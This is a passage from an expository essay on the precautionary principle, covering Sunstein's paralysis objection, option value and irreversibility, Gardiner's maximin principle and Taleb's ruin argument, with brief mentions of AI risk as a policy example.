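Defenders of the precautionary principle can explain away lost benefits more easily than substitute risks. They can say that a patient who dies waiting for a drug dies of the disease, and that the principle covers only harms that people cause. This reply doesn't work for nuclear power, because people also cause the harm from coal smoke. Defenders need another reason to apply the principle to reactors but not to the coal plants that would replace them.

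A single substance can both harm and protect. Ground-level ozone may kill people, but there is also evidence that it reduces skin cancer and cataracts. On Sunstein's reading, the strong principle would require both strict regulation of ozone and no regulation at all.

### No guidance or perverse guidance

Sunstein distinguishes his objection from that of Frank Cross, a legal scholar who argued in 1996 that following the precautionary principle often has the perverse effect of increasing danger. Sunstein's objection is that the principle gives regulators no guidance at all. Peter Huber had already made a complaint similar to Cross's, about rules that kept out products safer than the ones in use.

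Both can be right about different regulators. A regulator who looks only at the risks of a new product gets a definite answer, which may be harmful, while one who looks at all the risks gets no answer. Sunstein concludes that no country can be highly precautionary about everything, and that countries differ in which risks they guard against. For example, Europe was stricter than the United States about hormones in beef but less strict about mad cow disease.

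Some defenders of the principle think Sunstein attacks a straw man. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Randall replied in 2011 that Sunstein assumes any risk triggers the principle, and that the risks of action and inaction are typically about equal. Randall's first point is a fair criticism of Sunstein's wording, since most formulations refer to severe dangers. But dozens of deaths a year from arsenic would count as severe on most readings. And the proof doesn't require the risks to be equal. If one option might kill a hundred people and another might kill five, both might cause serious harm, so the principle as stated forbids both. To choose the second option, the regulator needs a rule that compares the sizes of the harms.

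Critics who list the side effects of regulation may also be counting selectively. In *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* (2002), Rascoff and Revesz criticized the method of listing countervailing risks that Graham and Wiener had set out in *Risk versus Risk*, and named Sunstein among its advocates. They argued that the method counts extra risks but leaves out extra benefits. Limits on carbon monoxide from car exhausts, for instance, reduced air pollution as intended and also reduced deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide. Measures against greenhouse gases can be expected to reduce ordinary air pollution too.

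Rascoff and Revesz argue that American institutions made the bias worse. Agencies tended to ignore both harmful and beneficial side effects when drafting rules. The White House office that reviewed the drafts and the courts then paid more attention to the harmful ones. Rascoff and Revesz want agencies to list the beneficial side effects from the start, which could change whether many rules appear justified. In the arsenic example, if the equipment that removes arsenic also removed other contaminants, every figure for net lives saved would rise.

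Sunstein calls the point important in a footnote to his 2003 article, but the strong principle still forbids every option. If a regulation has extra benefits, doing without it is more dangerous than people thought, which is a further reason to forbid inaction. The regulation still has its own risks, so the principle forbids it too. The point matters to someone who weighs the risks of regulating against the risks of not regulating, as Sunstein thinks regulators should.

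### Rewriting the remedy

Ahteensuu tries to save the principle by changing its remedy. He starts by asking what critics mean when they call it incoherent. The wording of the standard texts is consistent, since they don't tell people both to take a precaution and not to take it. People apply the principle inconsistently, but they misuse other principles in the same way. The remaining charge is that the principle gives contradictory instructions once people also apply it to the risks of precautions.

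His solution is to require that a precautionary measure not itself plausibly impose an unacceptable risk on health or the environment. He also rejects any demand for proof that an activity is completely harmless, because nobody can test for dangers nobody has thought of. Some official wordings, such as Wingspread's clause on alternatives, already suggest a similar approach.

The new clause removes the paralysis, but it introduces a baseline, because the status quo becomes the default option. Suppose one country runs nuclear reactors and is considering a ban, and coal is the only replacement. If the harms of coal are unacceptable, the clause rules out the ban and the reactors keep running. Suppose another country burns coal and is considering replacing it with reactors. If the risk of a meltdown is unacceptable, the clause rules out the reactors and the country keeps burning coal. The two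 countries have the same evidence about the same technologies, but they reach opposite results because they started with different power sources. The clause works much better if there is a third source of power without unacceptable risks, since both countries could then switch to it.

Ahteensuu also cites Marc Saner's proposal to apply the principle to the decision to adopt it. Regulators would then stop tightening precautions when further tightening would do more harm than good. To find that point, they would have to add up the risks on each side. Sunstein had predicted that amending the principle to avoid paralysis would make it increasingly resemble an ordinary weighing of health benefits against health harms.

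Ahteensuu grants that if both an action and its omission carry unacceptable risks, the principle prohibits both. He sets this case aside because he thinks critics usually worry about extreme possibilities that nobody can rule out. That is true of Manson's argument, but Sunstein's main examples involve harms for which there is at least some evidence. Later defenders, including Steel, dealt with such cases more directly.

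### Why the principle seems to give an answer

Sunstein argues that the strong principle forbids every option, and that many people still find it useful because they notice only some of the risks. He describes five habits of thought that keep them from noticing the rest.

*Loss aversion* means that people mind losing something more than they enjoy gaining it. In one set of experiments, people who had received a coffee mug valued it far more than people who hadn't. People measure a new technology's gains and losses from the status quo, so its harms seem worse than going without its benefits. People also tolerate familiar risks, such as driving, more readily than unfamiliar ones of the same size.

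Many people also believe that *nature is benign* and that danger comes mainly from human interference. They trust natural chemicals more than synthetic ones, but in one survey 85% of toxicologists disagreed that natural chemicals are generally less harmful. One study attributed 1,265 cancer deaths a year in England to ionising radiation, and only 25 of those to human sources.

The *availability heuristic* is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. People buy more earthquake insurance after an earthquake, then less as the memory fades. They worry more about plane crashes than heat waves, even though a heat wave in Chicago killed over five hundred people in 1995.

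*Probability neglect* goes further, in that people hardly consider the odds. Researchers asked volunteers how much they would pay to avoid the chance of a $20 penalty, or of a painful but not dangerous electric shock. These were the median answers.

| Threat | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

A 99-fold increase in probability made people willing to pay 18 times as much to avoid the penalty, but only 1.4 times as much to avoid the shock. Sunstein found a similar effect with arsenic. When he described the resulting cancers vividly, people offered more to reduce the risk, but the amount depended less on whether the chance of death was one in a million or one in 100,000.

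Finally, people overlook how a change in one part of a system affects the rest, a failure Sunstein calls *system neglect*. The psychologist Dietrich Dörner asked volunteers to improve life in a simulated region. Many caused disasters. Some added cattle without foreseeing that the herds would strip the pasture, while others drilled wells without considering the effect on the food supply. The few who did well either took small, reversible steps or foresaw the full range of effects.

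Each of these habits can make the principle seem to give guidance even when it forbids every option. Loss aversion makes people treat the status quo as the default, and the belief that nature is benign makes them treat untouched nature that way. Availability and probability neglect crudely filter harms, because people notice only the vivid ones. System neglect leads people to overlook the harm that the remedy does. People who think they are just applying the principle may have picked a baseline without noticing.

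The experiments are good evidence that people have these habits, but weaker evidence that the habits explain why people support precaution, since most tested reactions to mugs, shocks or hypothetical cattle. Even if the habits do explain it, that doesn't show that the baseline is a bad one. Sunstein grants that extra caution about new risks is sensible when nobody can assign them probabilities, though he thinks people take it too far.

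### The reversal test

*The Reversal Test* (2006), by the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, proposes a way to tell a justified preference for the status quo from bias. When someone thinks increasing a quantity would be bad, Bostrom and Ord ask whether decreasing it would be good. If the person thinks that would be bad too, they are claiming the present level is at least close to the best one. That would be a striking coincidence if nobody chose the level for good reasons, so they owe an explanation. If they can't give one, status quo bias is a likely cause.

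Bostrom and Ord's main example is human intelligence. Many people object to raising it by medical means, but hardly any of them would want to lower it. Similarly, someone who opposes lowering the arsenic limit from 50 to 10 parts per billion should say whether 90 would be better than 50 and, if not, why 50 is about right.

There can be good reasons to keep a quantity at its present level. The burden of moving to a better level may outweigh the benefit, as with Shavell's factory that already has a working scrubber. Evolution may have adjusted the quantity to conditions that still hold. The change itself may be risky. But Bostrom and Ord point out that unknown effects could be good as well as bad, so uncertainty alone doesn't show that the present level is best.

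The *double reversal test* is for people who still prefer the status quo after giving such answers. Suppose a poison gets into the water supply, where nobody can remove it, and will slightly damage everyone's brain. A safe gene therapy would permanently raise intelligence by just enough to make up for the damage, and most people would agree to use it. Years later the poison starts to disappear, so everyone is about to become cleverer than they were before the accident. Almost nobody would want the government to add more poison to keep intelligence where it is. But anyone who opposes adding it is accepting the same result that the therapy would have produced without the poison. Bostrom and Ord take this as strong, though not conclusive, evidence that using the therapy would have been good even if there had been no poison.

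The test is convincing about which level of intelligence is better, but less so about whether to take a risk to reach it, because the example assumes that the therapy is safe. If the therapy might have serious side effects, a person could reasonably accept it to prevent brain damage that was otherwise certain, but refuse it as a mere improvement. By the time the poison disappears, everyone has already run the risk of the therapy, so their willingness to keep its benefits doesn't show that the risk was worth taking. The therapy is also permanent, whereas someone who puts it off can usually still have it later, when doctors know more about the side effects.

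## Irreversible harm: from option value in 1974 to a precautionary rule in 2006

In 1974 economists showed that when one option is permanent, such as a gene therapy, and new information is on its way, an option that leaves the choice open has extra value, which economists call *option value*. This result gave defenders of precaution a reason to adopt a harm filter that limits the principle to irreversible harms. If only one option threatens such a harm, the principle no longer forbids every option.

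### Damming a valley

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to preserve a redwood forest or let loggers clear it. Clearing a virgin forest is irreversible, and nobody yet knows how much people will value it in future. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, restate the finding that an official who ignores the prospect of learning more about the land's value will inevitably understate the case for preserving it. The French economist Claude Henry published a similar result in 1974.

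Suppose a government can dam a valley. The dam yields 6 in the first period and 10 in the second. The wild valley yields nothing in the first period and either 0 or 30 in the second, with equal probability. The higher value might come from a medicinal plant, for instance. Everyone will know which value is correct by the start of the second period. The government can't restore the valley after flooding it, but if it waits, it can still build the dam in the second period and receive the 10.

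| Plan | Valley worth 0 | Valley worth 30 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dam now | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Never dam | 0 | 30 | 15 |
| Wait, then choose | 10 | 30 | 20 |

The third plan is better than the other two. The government gives up the 6 that an early dam would yield, but it avoids flooding a valley worth 30 for a dam worth 10. That mistake would lose 20 and would happen half the time, so the information is worth 10 on average, more than the 6 it gives up. An official who compares only the first two plans will build the dam, since 16 is more than 15. If the dam yielded 11 in its first period instead of 6, the government should build it at once. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, applied the same test to business. A firm should make an irreversible investment only when deferring it costs more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting.

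Environmental economists and investment theorists define option value somewhat differently, as Traeger (2013) explains in *What's the Option?* In this example, leaving the valley wild for now is worth 20 to a government that will learn and 15 to one that won't, so its option value is 5. The gain over the better of the two fixed plans is 4.

All these figures are ordinary expected values, so the government does not have to be risk-averse to reach this conclusion, and someone who rejects every precautionary principle can accept it. Waiting is also at least as good as promising to leave the valley wild for ever, because a government that waits can still leave it wild. Option value alone can therefore support a temporary halt to a technology, but not a permanent ban, which gives up the flexibility that waiting keeps.

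If the government can't assign probabilities, the choice depends on which decision rule it uses. Maximin favours damming now, because the worst outcome is 16, compared with 10 for waiting. But if the government counts flooding a valuable valley as a loss of 30, damming now could yield −14 while waiting yields at least 0, so maximin favours waiting. Minimax regret favours waiting under either scoring, because waiting falls short of the better choice by at most 6, while damming now could fall short by 14.

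### When the chance to build may lapse

The table assumes that the government can still build in the second period. But it might lose that chance while it waits, with probability *q*, perhaps because a foreign lender withdraws an offer. The loss matters only if the valley proves worthless, since otherwise the government wouldn't build anyway. If the valley is worthless, waiting yields 10 × (1 − *q*) on average, so the overall average for waiting falls to 20 − 5*q*. Waiting is still the best plan when *q* is 0.5, with an average of 17.5. At 0.8 it averages 16, the same as damming now, and above 0.8 it is worse than damming now.

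Both plans now risk a permanent loss, since building early destroys the valley and waiting may lose the dam. Advice to avoid irreversible losses wouldn't help the government choose, and the expected values favour building early if a lapse is likely enough. An online essay, *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, makes the same point about decisions in general. Delay often reduces the total benefit, and sometimes the opportunity is lost.

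Waiting helps only if it also produces an answer. Suppose it does so with probability *s*, independently of whether the chance to build lapses. If no answer comes, the government's best choice in the second period is to keep the valley wild, which is worth 15 on average, less than the 16 from building at the start. Waiting is therefore worth 15 + 5*s*(1 − *q*), which exceeds 16 only if *s*(1 − *q*) is above one fifth. With an even chance of an answer and a 70% chance of a lapse, the product is 0.15, so the government should build now.

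Sometimes people can learn the effects of a project only by going ahead with it. Charlier shows in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* that the advantage of waiting can then disappear, using the release of genetically modified organisms as an example. In the valley example, *s* would be zero, so waiting would yield 15 and damming 16. A small trial might supply the evidence at less risk, but only if researchers could contain it.

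In other cases, waiting is the irreversible option. Fisher and Hanemann discuss lakes where nutrients from sewage feed algae. The algae sink to the bottom and release the nutrients again, so the lake recovers slowly even after the sewage stops. Trout may never return if another fish has taken their place. A town can turn off a treatment plant if it learns that the lake was safe, but it can't bring back the trout if it waits too long to build one. Here option value is a reason to build, whereas in the valley it was a reason not to. It favours whichever option keeps more choices open, whether that means acting or waiting.

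### When expected learning justifies more precaution

In the valley, the early decision affects the later one only by removing a choice. Pollution is often different, because today's emissions also add directly to later damage. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) model this case. People consume a product that may turn out to be toxic, and the damage is proportional to the amount that has accumulated. The researchers compare two societies with the same beliefs about the danger today. In one, scientists will produce better evidence before the second period. The researchers ask whether that society should consume less now because it expects to learn more.

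The prospect of better evidence has two opposing effects on how much of a product a society consumes today. The society will be able to consume freely if the product proves safe and cut back if it doesn't, so it can expect to be better off, which is a reason to worry less and consume more now. But its future consumption also becomes less predictable, because it will depend on the evidence, and people who face an uncertain future often save for it. Saving here means consuming less of the product today.

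The strength of the first effect depends on how much people dislike risk, and that of the second on their *prudence*, which is their tendency to save more when the future becomes riskier. If *v* is the utility that people get from consumption in the second period, and each prime mark stands for a derivative, then:

- absolute risk aversion is *A* = −*v*″/*v*′
- absolute prudence is *P* = −*v*‴/*v*″

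Gollier and colleagues prove that better information justifies lower consumption now only if *P* is at least 2*A*. This condition is also sufficient for some families of preferences, and for simple risks such as those with only two possible levels of damage. In other cases, better information can justify either lower or higher consumption now, depending on the particular risk.

Economists often assume that people's attitude to risking a given fraction of their consumption does not depend on how rich they are. A single number, relative risk aversion, then describes that attitude. The condition requires this number to be at most 1. Someone with a value of 1 is indifferent to a gamble equally likely to double or halve their consumption. Someone with a lower value would accept the gamble, and someone with a higher value would refuse it, as many people surely would. Gollier and colleagues report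 estimates ranging from 0.1 to 100, so the data do not settle whether the condition holds.

So far, the model has allowed people to remove as much of the toxin as they like. Gollier and colleagues then assumed that nobody can remove it faster than it decays, which reintroduces option value. They calculated how first-period consumption changes as the evidence improves from useless to moderately informative. At the top of this range, the evidence shifts the odds of serious damage from even to either 70:30 or 30:70.

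| Relative risk aversion | If people can remove the toxin | If they can't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Consumption falls from 10 to 4 | It falls from 10 to less than 2 |
| 1 | No change | It falls once the evidence is good enough |
| 2 | It rises | It falls over part of the range and rises over another part |

In the last row of the table, option value favours restraint but the other effects favour consumption, and either can be stronger. Gollier and Treich later concluded that the advice to preserve more flexibility under more uncertainty has a weak economic basis. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* is more favourable, reporting that irreversibility justifies restraint in more cases than economists had generally recognised. It also reports that the effect fails when people are very reluctant to let their consumption vary over time. In the standard model such people are also highly averse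 to risk, so this exception agrees with the table's last row.

People seem to follow Henry's reasoning in simple choices. In *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, Rauchs and Willinger (1996) varied how much information their subjects expected to receive. The results strongly supported Henry's prediction that people who expect to learn more will commit themselves less, but they don't settle whether society should choose the same way about pollution.

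### Sunstein's rule for irreversible harm

Sunstein, the best-known critic of the strong principle, used option value to justify a narrower rule, the *Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle*. He proposed it in a 2006 law review article and developed it in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008). Under this rule, regulators who face an irreversible loss and are uncertain about its size, likelihood or timing should be willing to pay a premium to keep their choices open. He gives no formula for the premium, which depends on the details of the case.

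His main example is climate change. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere so long that waiting for better evidence may leave future governments with few good choices. The judge Richard Posner had argued that moderate cuts in emissions are like buying an option, since they would let people stop or slow global warming later at a lower cost. If the threat turned out to be small, governments wouldn't have to use the option.

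Sunstein thinks option value misses part of what people mean when they call the loss of a species irreversible. They also mean that the species is unique and irreplaceable. If engineers destroyed a wild river and dug an artificial one, many people would deny that they had replaced what was lost, even if the new river looked the same. This kind of irreversibility doesn't depend on learning, so the loss of a species would matter in this way even if everyone already knew all its consequences.

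Something can be irreplaceable without being infinitely valuable. People love their friends but won't pay unlimited sums to visit them, and they don't protect their children from every risk. Sunstein concludes that regulators should consider the special nature of losing irreplaceable things when they make trade-offs, but he doesn't derive a particular rule from this.

Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, makes the rule sound more conservative by describing it as paying a premium to "freeze the status quo" and maintain flexibility while new information comes in. These aims differ, because the town with the polluted lake loses flexibility if it freezes its present policy, and so does a country that keeps burning coal. Only the aim of maintaining flexibility follows from the 1974 argument.

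### Permanent losses on both sides

Every act and every delay is irreversible in a trivial sense. Sunstein's example is someone who plays tennis instead of working and can never get that afternoon back. If a company delays drilling for oil in Alaska by five years, nobody can go back and supply the oil in those years. A precautionary rule that covered all such losses would apply to every decision, so it must cover only losses that are also serious. Losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, for example, but nobody wants a precautionary principle for it. Sunstein accepts that irreversibility then looks like one aspect of a harm's severity, and that the rule comes close to a principle about catastrophic harm.

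Reversibility is also a matter of degree. People can often restore a damaged area at some cost, and even a lost forest may grow back in some form. To separate reversible harms from irreversible ones, a regulator must decide how much expense or delay makes restoration impractical.

A more serious difficulty is that money spent on precautions usually can't be recovered. If a power company installs filters and the pollutant turns out to be harmless, it can't sell the filters for what they cost. Gollier and colleagues mention a 1996 model by Kolstad in which society can't quickly reduce its pollution controls once it has built them. In that model, the prospect of learning doesn't justify extra precaution. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, identifies two irreversibilities in climate policy, the warming itself and the unrecoverable cost of preventing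 it. Fisher concluded in 2001 that one can't tell in the abstract whether these two irreversibilities justify cutting emissions earlier or later.

Few studies have measured how much option value matters in practice. According to the OECD, a 2002 study of forests in Costa Rica by Bulte and colleagues found that option value justified more conservation, but that ordinary questions of valuation mattered considerably more. Option value can also count against environmental protection, because the prospect of learning more can make people less willing to pay for protection now. For a study published in 2008, Corrigan and colleagues asked a small sample of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa. To these respondents, being able to wait a year and learn more about the benefits before committing themselves was worth more than 75% of what they would pay on average for the improvement.

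A defender could reply that wasted filters are only a loss of money, whereas nothing can replace an extinct species. This is a good reply when the precaution costs only money, but precautions can also destroy irreplaceable things. If the government keeps the valley wild and burns coal instead of building the dam, the extra warming may help to wipe out species elsewhere. Human deaths raise the same problem. Each death is permanent and each person unique, so a rule limited to irreplaceable losses covers both the deaths a new drug might cause and those of patients who die waiting for it.

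American courts faced this problem when campaigners asked them to stop projects that might damage the environment. Some appeal courts used to presume that such damage was irreparable, so they were likely to order the project stopped. Even these courts made an exception if the order itself would cause irreparable environmental harm. For example, an order closing a logging road might prevent foresters from removing diseased trees and so let the infection spread through national forests. In 1987 the Supreme Court rejected the presumption and told judges to balance the harms on each side.

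Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, defended a more limited form of caution in 1989. His case concerned the law that requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before deciding on it. Breyer noted that officials are less likely to abandon a nearly complete project than one that has just begun. If they start building before finishing the study, its findings may come too late to change their minds, even though they could still legally stop. An order to halt the work keeps a real choice open until the study is ready. Sunstein approves of such orders when the risk to the environment is serious and the delay isn't too costly.

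### What a defender must add

A defender of the irreversible-harm rule has to specify which permanent losses count, whether by their size, by the lack of any substitute or by both, and then show that only one of the options threatens such a loss. If several do, Sunstein recommends assessing the likelihood and magnitude of the losses on all sides. This is sensible advice, but a regulator who follows it is comparing harms, and the rule no longer settles the choice. The comparison also requires at least rough probabilities, and precautionary rules were meant to help when nobody has them.

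A defender who relies on option value needs the wait to be useful, and so should be able to say what evidence is likely to arrive, when, and which decision it could change. The postponed option must also still be available at that point, which is disputed in the case of an AI halt. Waiting also imposes burdens, and Sunstein points out that these may fall mostly on those least able to bear them, as when poor countries have to limit their emissions.

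Whoever decides later must also be willing to act on the evidence. If the construction lobby is certain to get its dam in the second period, whatever the valley proves to be worth, waiting yields only 10, which is less than either damming now or protecting the valley for ever. Sunstein accepts that flexibility is sometimes harmful and that people may do better to bind themselves in advance, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast. A permanent ban, which option value alone never favours, can be the better choice for people who don't trust later decision-makers.

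## 2006 to 2025: restricting precaution to catastrophes

Many large decisions involve permanent losses whichever option is chosen. Catastrophes are rarer, so a precautionary principle that considers only catastrophes is more likely to rule out one option but not another. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner built such a principle around maximin, which compares options only by their worst outcomes.

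On its own, maximin often leads to absurd choices. The philosopher Steve Clarke retells an example by the economist John Harsanyi in *New Technologies, Common Sense and the Paradoxical Precautionary Principle* (2009). You live in New York and have two job offers. One is tedious, badly paid and close to home, and the other is an excellent job in Chicago that you can only accept by flying there at once. The plane might crash, so under maximin you stay in New York.

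Harsanyi was criticising John Rawls, who had imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing what place they would have in it. Rawls argued that they would use maximin. He agreed that it is usually a bad rule, but thought it suited choices with three special features. Gardiner turned these features into the conditions of a precautionary principle:

- The probabilities are unreliable. Decision-makers either have no information about them or have reason to discount it sharply.
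- There is little to gain. Decision-makers care relatively little about anything they might get above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The rejected options have unacceptable outcomes.

He also required the threats to be realistic. His example is a choice between two options with unknown odds.

| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | $100 | someone shoots you |
| Option B | $50 | a slap on the wrist |

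Maximin favours B, which seems right here because an extra $50 matters little to most people, a bullet is unacceptable, and a slap is easy to bear. Different details can change the result. If you knew that the chance of a bullet was one in ten million, and that B would almost certainly lead to the slap, A might be better. If you needed $100 for a medicine that would save your life, you would have a lot to gain from A, and B would no longer be safe.

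Clarke explains that people usually apply a strong precautionary principle to one proposal at a time, so they may reject every option in turn. Gardiner's principle avoids this paralysis because maximin compares the options with each other and never rejects all of them. But his conditions also require the guaranteed minimum to be acceptable. When every option could lead to something terrible, the principle doesn't apply, so it avoids the contradiction but gives the decision-maker no advice.

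Gardiner's main application is climate change. The climate system is so complex that nobody can reliably predict the size, timing or distribution of the damage, which may be catastrophic. Stabilising emissions would be expensive but, he thinks, manageable. The UN's climate panel does publish probabilities, but Gardiner (2010) argues in *Ethics and climate change* that most of them rest on expert judgement. Anyone who trusts those judgements, he argues, already has good reason to act, because many of the probabilities are high and the damage substantial, while anyone who distrusts them faces the kind of uncertainty he designed his principle for.

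### What the precaution may cost

Sunstein objected that the little-to-gain condition makes the principle trivial. If a society can remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe for a dollar, it obviously should, and nobody needs a principle to see that. But real precautions have significant downsides. Rapid cuts in emissions, for instance, could raise energy prices and cause unemployment and poverty.

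Gardiner answers that a large sum of money can still be a small sacrifice. Suppose the world could prevent catastrophic climate change and guarantee everyone a decent life, and people only had to accumulate their luxury goods two years later. This might cost an enormous amount of money, but people could reasonably care little about the delay. The economist Jonathan Aldred, cited in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, interprets the condition more strongly, to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them.

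The luxury example answers the charge of triviality well, but that depends on who bears the cuts. If the cuts left poor families without heating, those families would lose part of the decent life that the example guarantees. On Aldred's reading the sacrifice could be greater, but someone would have to say which outcomes are beyond compensation, and a famine might qualify as well as a flood.

Clarke objects that the condition excludes many disputes in which people appeal to precaution. Supporters of genetically modified crops say the crops could end hunger. Opponents reply that the crops are unlikely to do so and that there are other ways to end hunger, not that they care little about it. Gardiner counts this reply as an argument about whether there is much to gain, but Clarke finds that reading highly implausible.

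Gardiner's argument is stronger on one point. His condition concerns only what the crops would add to the safe option, so if ordinary farming could feed everyone, a person could care deeply about hunger and still see little to gain from the crops. But the claim that the crops will *probably* fail is a judgement of probability, so an opponent who relies on it can't also say that all probabilities in the case are too unreliable to use.

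Sunstein's alternative, the *Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, drops the little-to-gain condition. In its modest form, regulators take full account of the expected loss from a catastrophe even when it is very unlikely, since people easily neglect remote disasters. In stronger forms, they also pay for a margin of safety, as a household does when it buys insurance, and may use maximin if nobody can assign probabilities. A case either meets Gardiner's conditions or fails them, whereas Sunstein's rule adjusts the strength of the precaution according to its cost.

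### Sunstein on maximin and AI

In a later paper on Knightian uncertainty, where the probabilities are unknown, Sunstein suggests that a regulator might consider both how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes and what society loses by following maximin.

Suppose one option has a best outcome of 10 and a worst of −5, while another has a best of 15 and a worst of −6. Under maximin, one would choose the first, giving up 5 in the best case to save 1 in the worst. That is sensible if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, but probably not otherwise. Sunstein also imagines a technology that, compared with a ban, might bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million. Under maximin, one would choose the ban. If society can easily absorb the loss, Sunstein would consider *maximax*, the opposite rule, which is to choose the option with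 the best possible outcome.

The regulator can make this comparison without probabilities, but must know roughly how much worse one outcome is than another, not just which is worse. Without this comparison, a society that faced many hazards and followed maximin might spend everything on removing one possible catastrophe of unknown probability, and have nothing left for extremely bad events with a 90% chance of happening.

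Some economists object that only an infinitely risk-averse person would use maximin. Sunstein replies that this assumes the person can assign probabilities to outcomes, which Knightian uncertainty rules out. He accepts that the objection has some force when the range of probabilities is known. If the chance of a terrible outcome lies between 0.02% and 0.05%, giving up everything else to avoid it may be excessive. He also thinks that uncertainty without such limits is rare in regulation.

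AI is one of his examples of where it may arise. He asks whether the chance that AI will cause horrific harm in the next 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and sees no basis for an answer. That would be a reason to consider maximin. But removing the worst cases would also forfeit extraordinary gains in money, health and safety, so it is doubtful that there is little to gain from taking the risk.

*Break-even analysis* can settle some of these choices. If a technology will cost society $500 million and bring between $600 million and $500 billion in benefits, a ban is a mistake even if the benefits are at the low end. The method fails when costs and benefits could each be anywhere from zero to hundreds of billions of dollars or more, with human extinction among the possible costs.

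Sunstein concludes that maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is far worse than the others', the possible gains are similar, and following the rule doesn't mean giving up a great deal. He thinks no simple rule is defensible in the hardest cases. But he considers strong protective measures reasonable against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability if waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he isn't troubled that society might take too many. That tolerance of excess precaution suits measures that cost money better than measures that might themselves cause many deaths.

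The philosopher Mariam Thalos had gone further in 2009, arguing in *There is no core to precaution* that no single rule captures precaution. Thalos's model is navigation, in which people use different precautionary practices at different stages, from first confronting a dilemma to resolving it. A ship's captain, for example, might post a lookout, slow down in fog and keep enough fuel to turn back. None of these is a stronger or weaker version of another, so Thalos also rejects ranking precautionary principles from weak to strong.

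This is a good objection to Gardiner's claim to have found the core of precaution, but a weaker objection to his rule as advice for one kind of choice. For example, a captain who has posted a lookout and slowed down may still need a way to choose between two channels.

### Ruin that spreads

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) apply the principle only when harm could spread through a whole system and cause *ruin*, a loss from which the system cannot recover. Examples of ruin are the extinction of a species and the bankruptcy of a gambler, who then can't keep betting. When an activity carries a risk of system-wide ruin, whoever proposes it must show with near-certainty that it is safe. They recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis for local harm.

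Their main argument is that small chances of ruin accumulate. If an activity has a probability *p* of causing ruin each time, the probability of ruin after *n* repetitions is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The table uses their example of a one-in-ten-thousand risk.

| Times society takes the risk | Chance of ruin |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 50,000 | 99.3% |

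A person who calls one risk reasonable because it is a "one-off" will call the next one reasonable too. Taleb and colleagues conclude that society should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if the ruin were inevitable.

The arithmetic is right if the risks are independent and don't shrink. If each new risk were half the size of the one before, the total would never exceed 0.02%, however many risks society took. The argument is therefore strong against a policy of accepting such risks indefinitely, but weaker against a single exception.

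Doing nothing can also be a repeated gamble. Suppose a society already faces a 0.02% chance of ruin from some disease every year, which adds up to almost 2% over a century. A new technology has a 0.1% chance of causing ruin when first used, but halves the yearly danger afterwards. The total over the century is then about 1.1%, so the reasoning about accumulation favours adopting the technology.

Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin lasts for ever and so does infinite harm, which no finite benefit can outweigh. Taken alone, this argument would have the same problem as Manson's catastrophe principle, since one can imagine almost any act leading to the end of the world. They respond that some risks, such as that of scratching one's nose, are practically zero, because life has survived trillions of small natural variations over three billion years.

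They reserve the principle for risks with *fat tails*, meaning that a single event can outweigh all the others together. Wealth has fat tails because one person can own more than the poorest two billion, whereas human weight has thin tails because nobody weighs as much as ten average adults. Connections between places make extreme harm more likely. A fault in one bank stays small if banks are independent, but in 2008 losses spread from firm to firm.

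Taleb and colleagues would not apply the principle to nuclear power in small quantities. An accident can be terrible, but it is local and engineers have studied the risks extensively, so a government can weigh costs against benefits. They would apply the principle only if the use of nuclear power grew so much that the threats were no longer local.

They think the precautionary principle clearly applies to genetically modified crops. The plants can breed with wild relatives, and nobody can separate them afterward. By 2014 almost 90% of corn and 94% of soybeans grown in America were genetically modified, so an unforeseen harm could reach nearly everyone who ate them. In traditional breeding, by contrast, a harmful variety tends to die out locally before it spreads.

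This argument shows that a mistake could spread widely, but not that it could cause ruin. A gene might reach every cornfield in the world and do little damage. Taleb and colleagues hold that analysts can recognise a systemic risk from the connections in a system, without knowing the specific harm. That requires little evidence of the harm itself. Looking back at earlier arguments for applying maximin to nuclear power and modified crops, Sunstein remarked that both examples now look badly out of date.

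Taleb and colleagues dismiss the danger of famine without modified crops as a "red herring", and compare the argument to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. They point to other remedies, such as adding vitamins to food and using less American corn for ethanol. These are good replies if the remedies are available in time, but they don't help a country that must decide this month whether to accept a shipment of modified maize, as Zambia had to in 2002. By their definition, though, even a famine there would be local harm, and so would not count in the way that ruin does.

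Their answer to the paralysis objection is similar. A pedestrian's fatal mistake in crossing a road doesn't spread harm to other people, so the principle doesn't apply to it. This deals with everyday risks but not with a choice between two threats to the whole system. For that case they recommend removing the source of a threat instead of adding a new intervention, because interventions are almost certain to have unforeseen effects. Their filter therefore includes a default assumption that removing something is safer than adding something. That assumption is plausible for a pollutant but less so for a technology that billions of people already depend on, because removing it might spread harm just as widely.

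### What makes a threat credible

All these rules need a way to exclude far-fetched disasters. Gardiner admitted that he had no principled way to separate realistic outcomes from unrealistic ones. His conditions also seem to conflict, since calling an outcome realistic seems to require knowing something about its probability.

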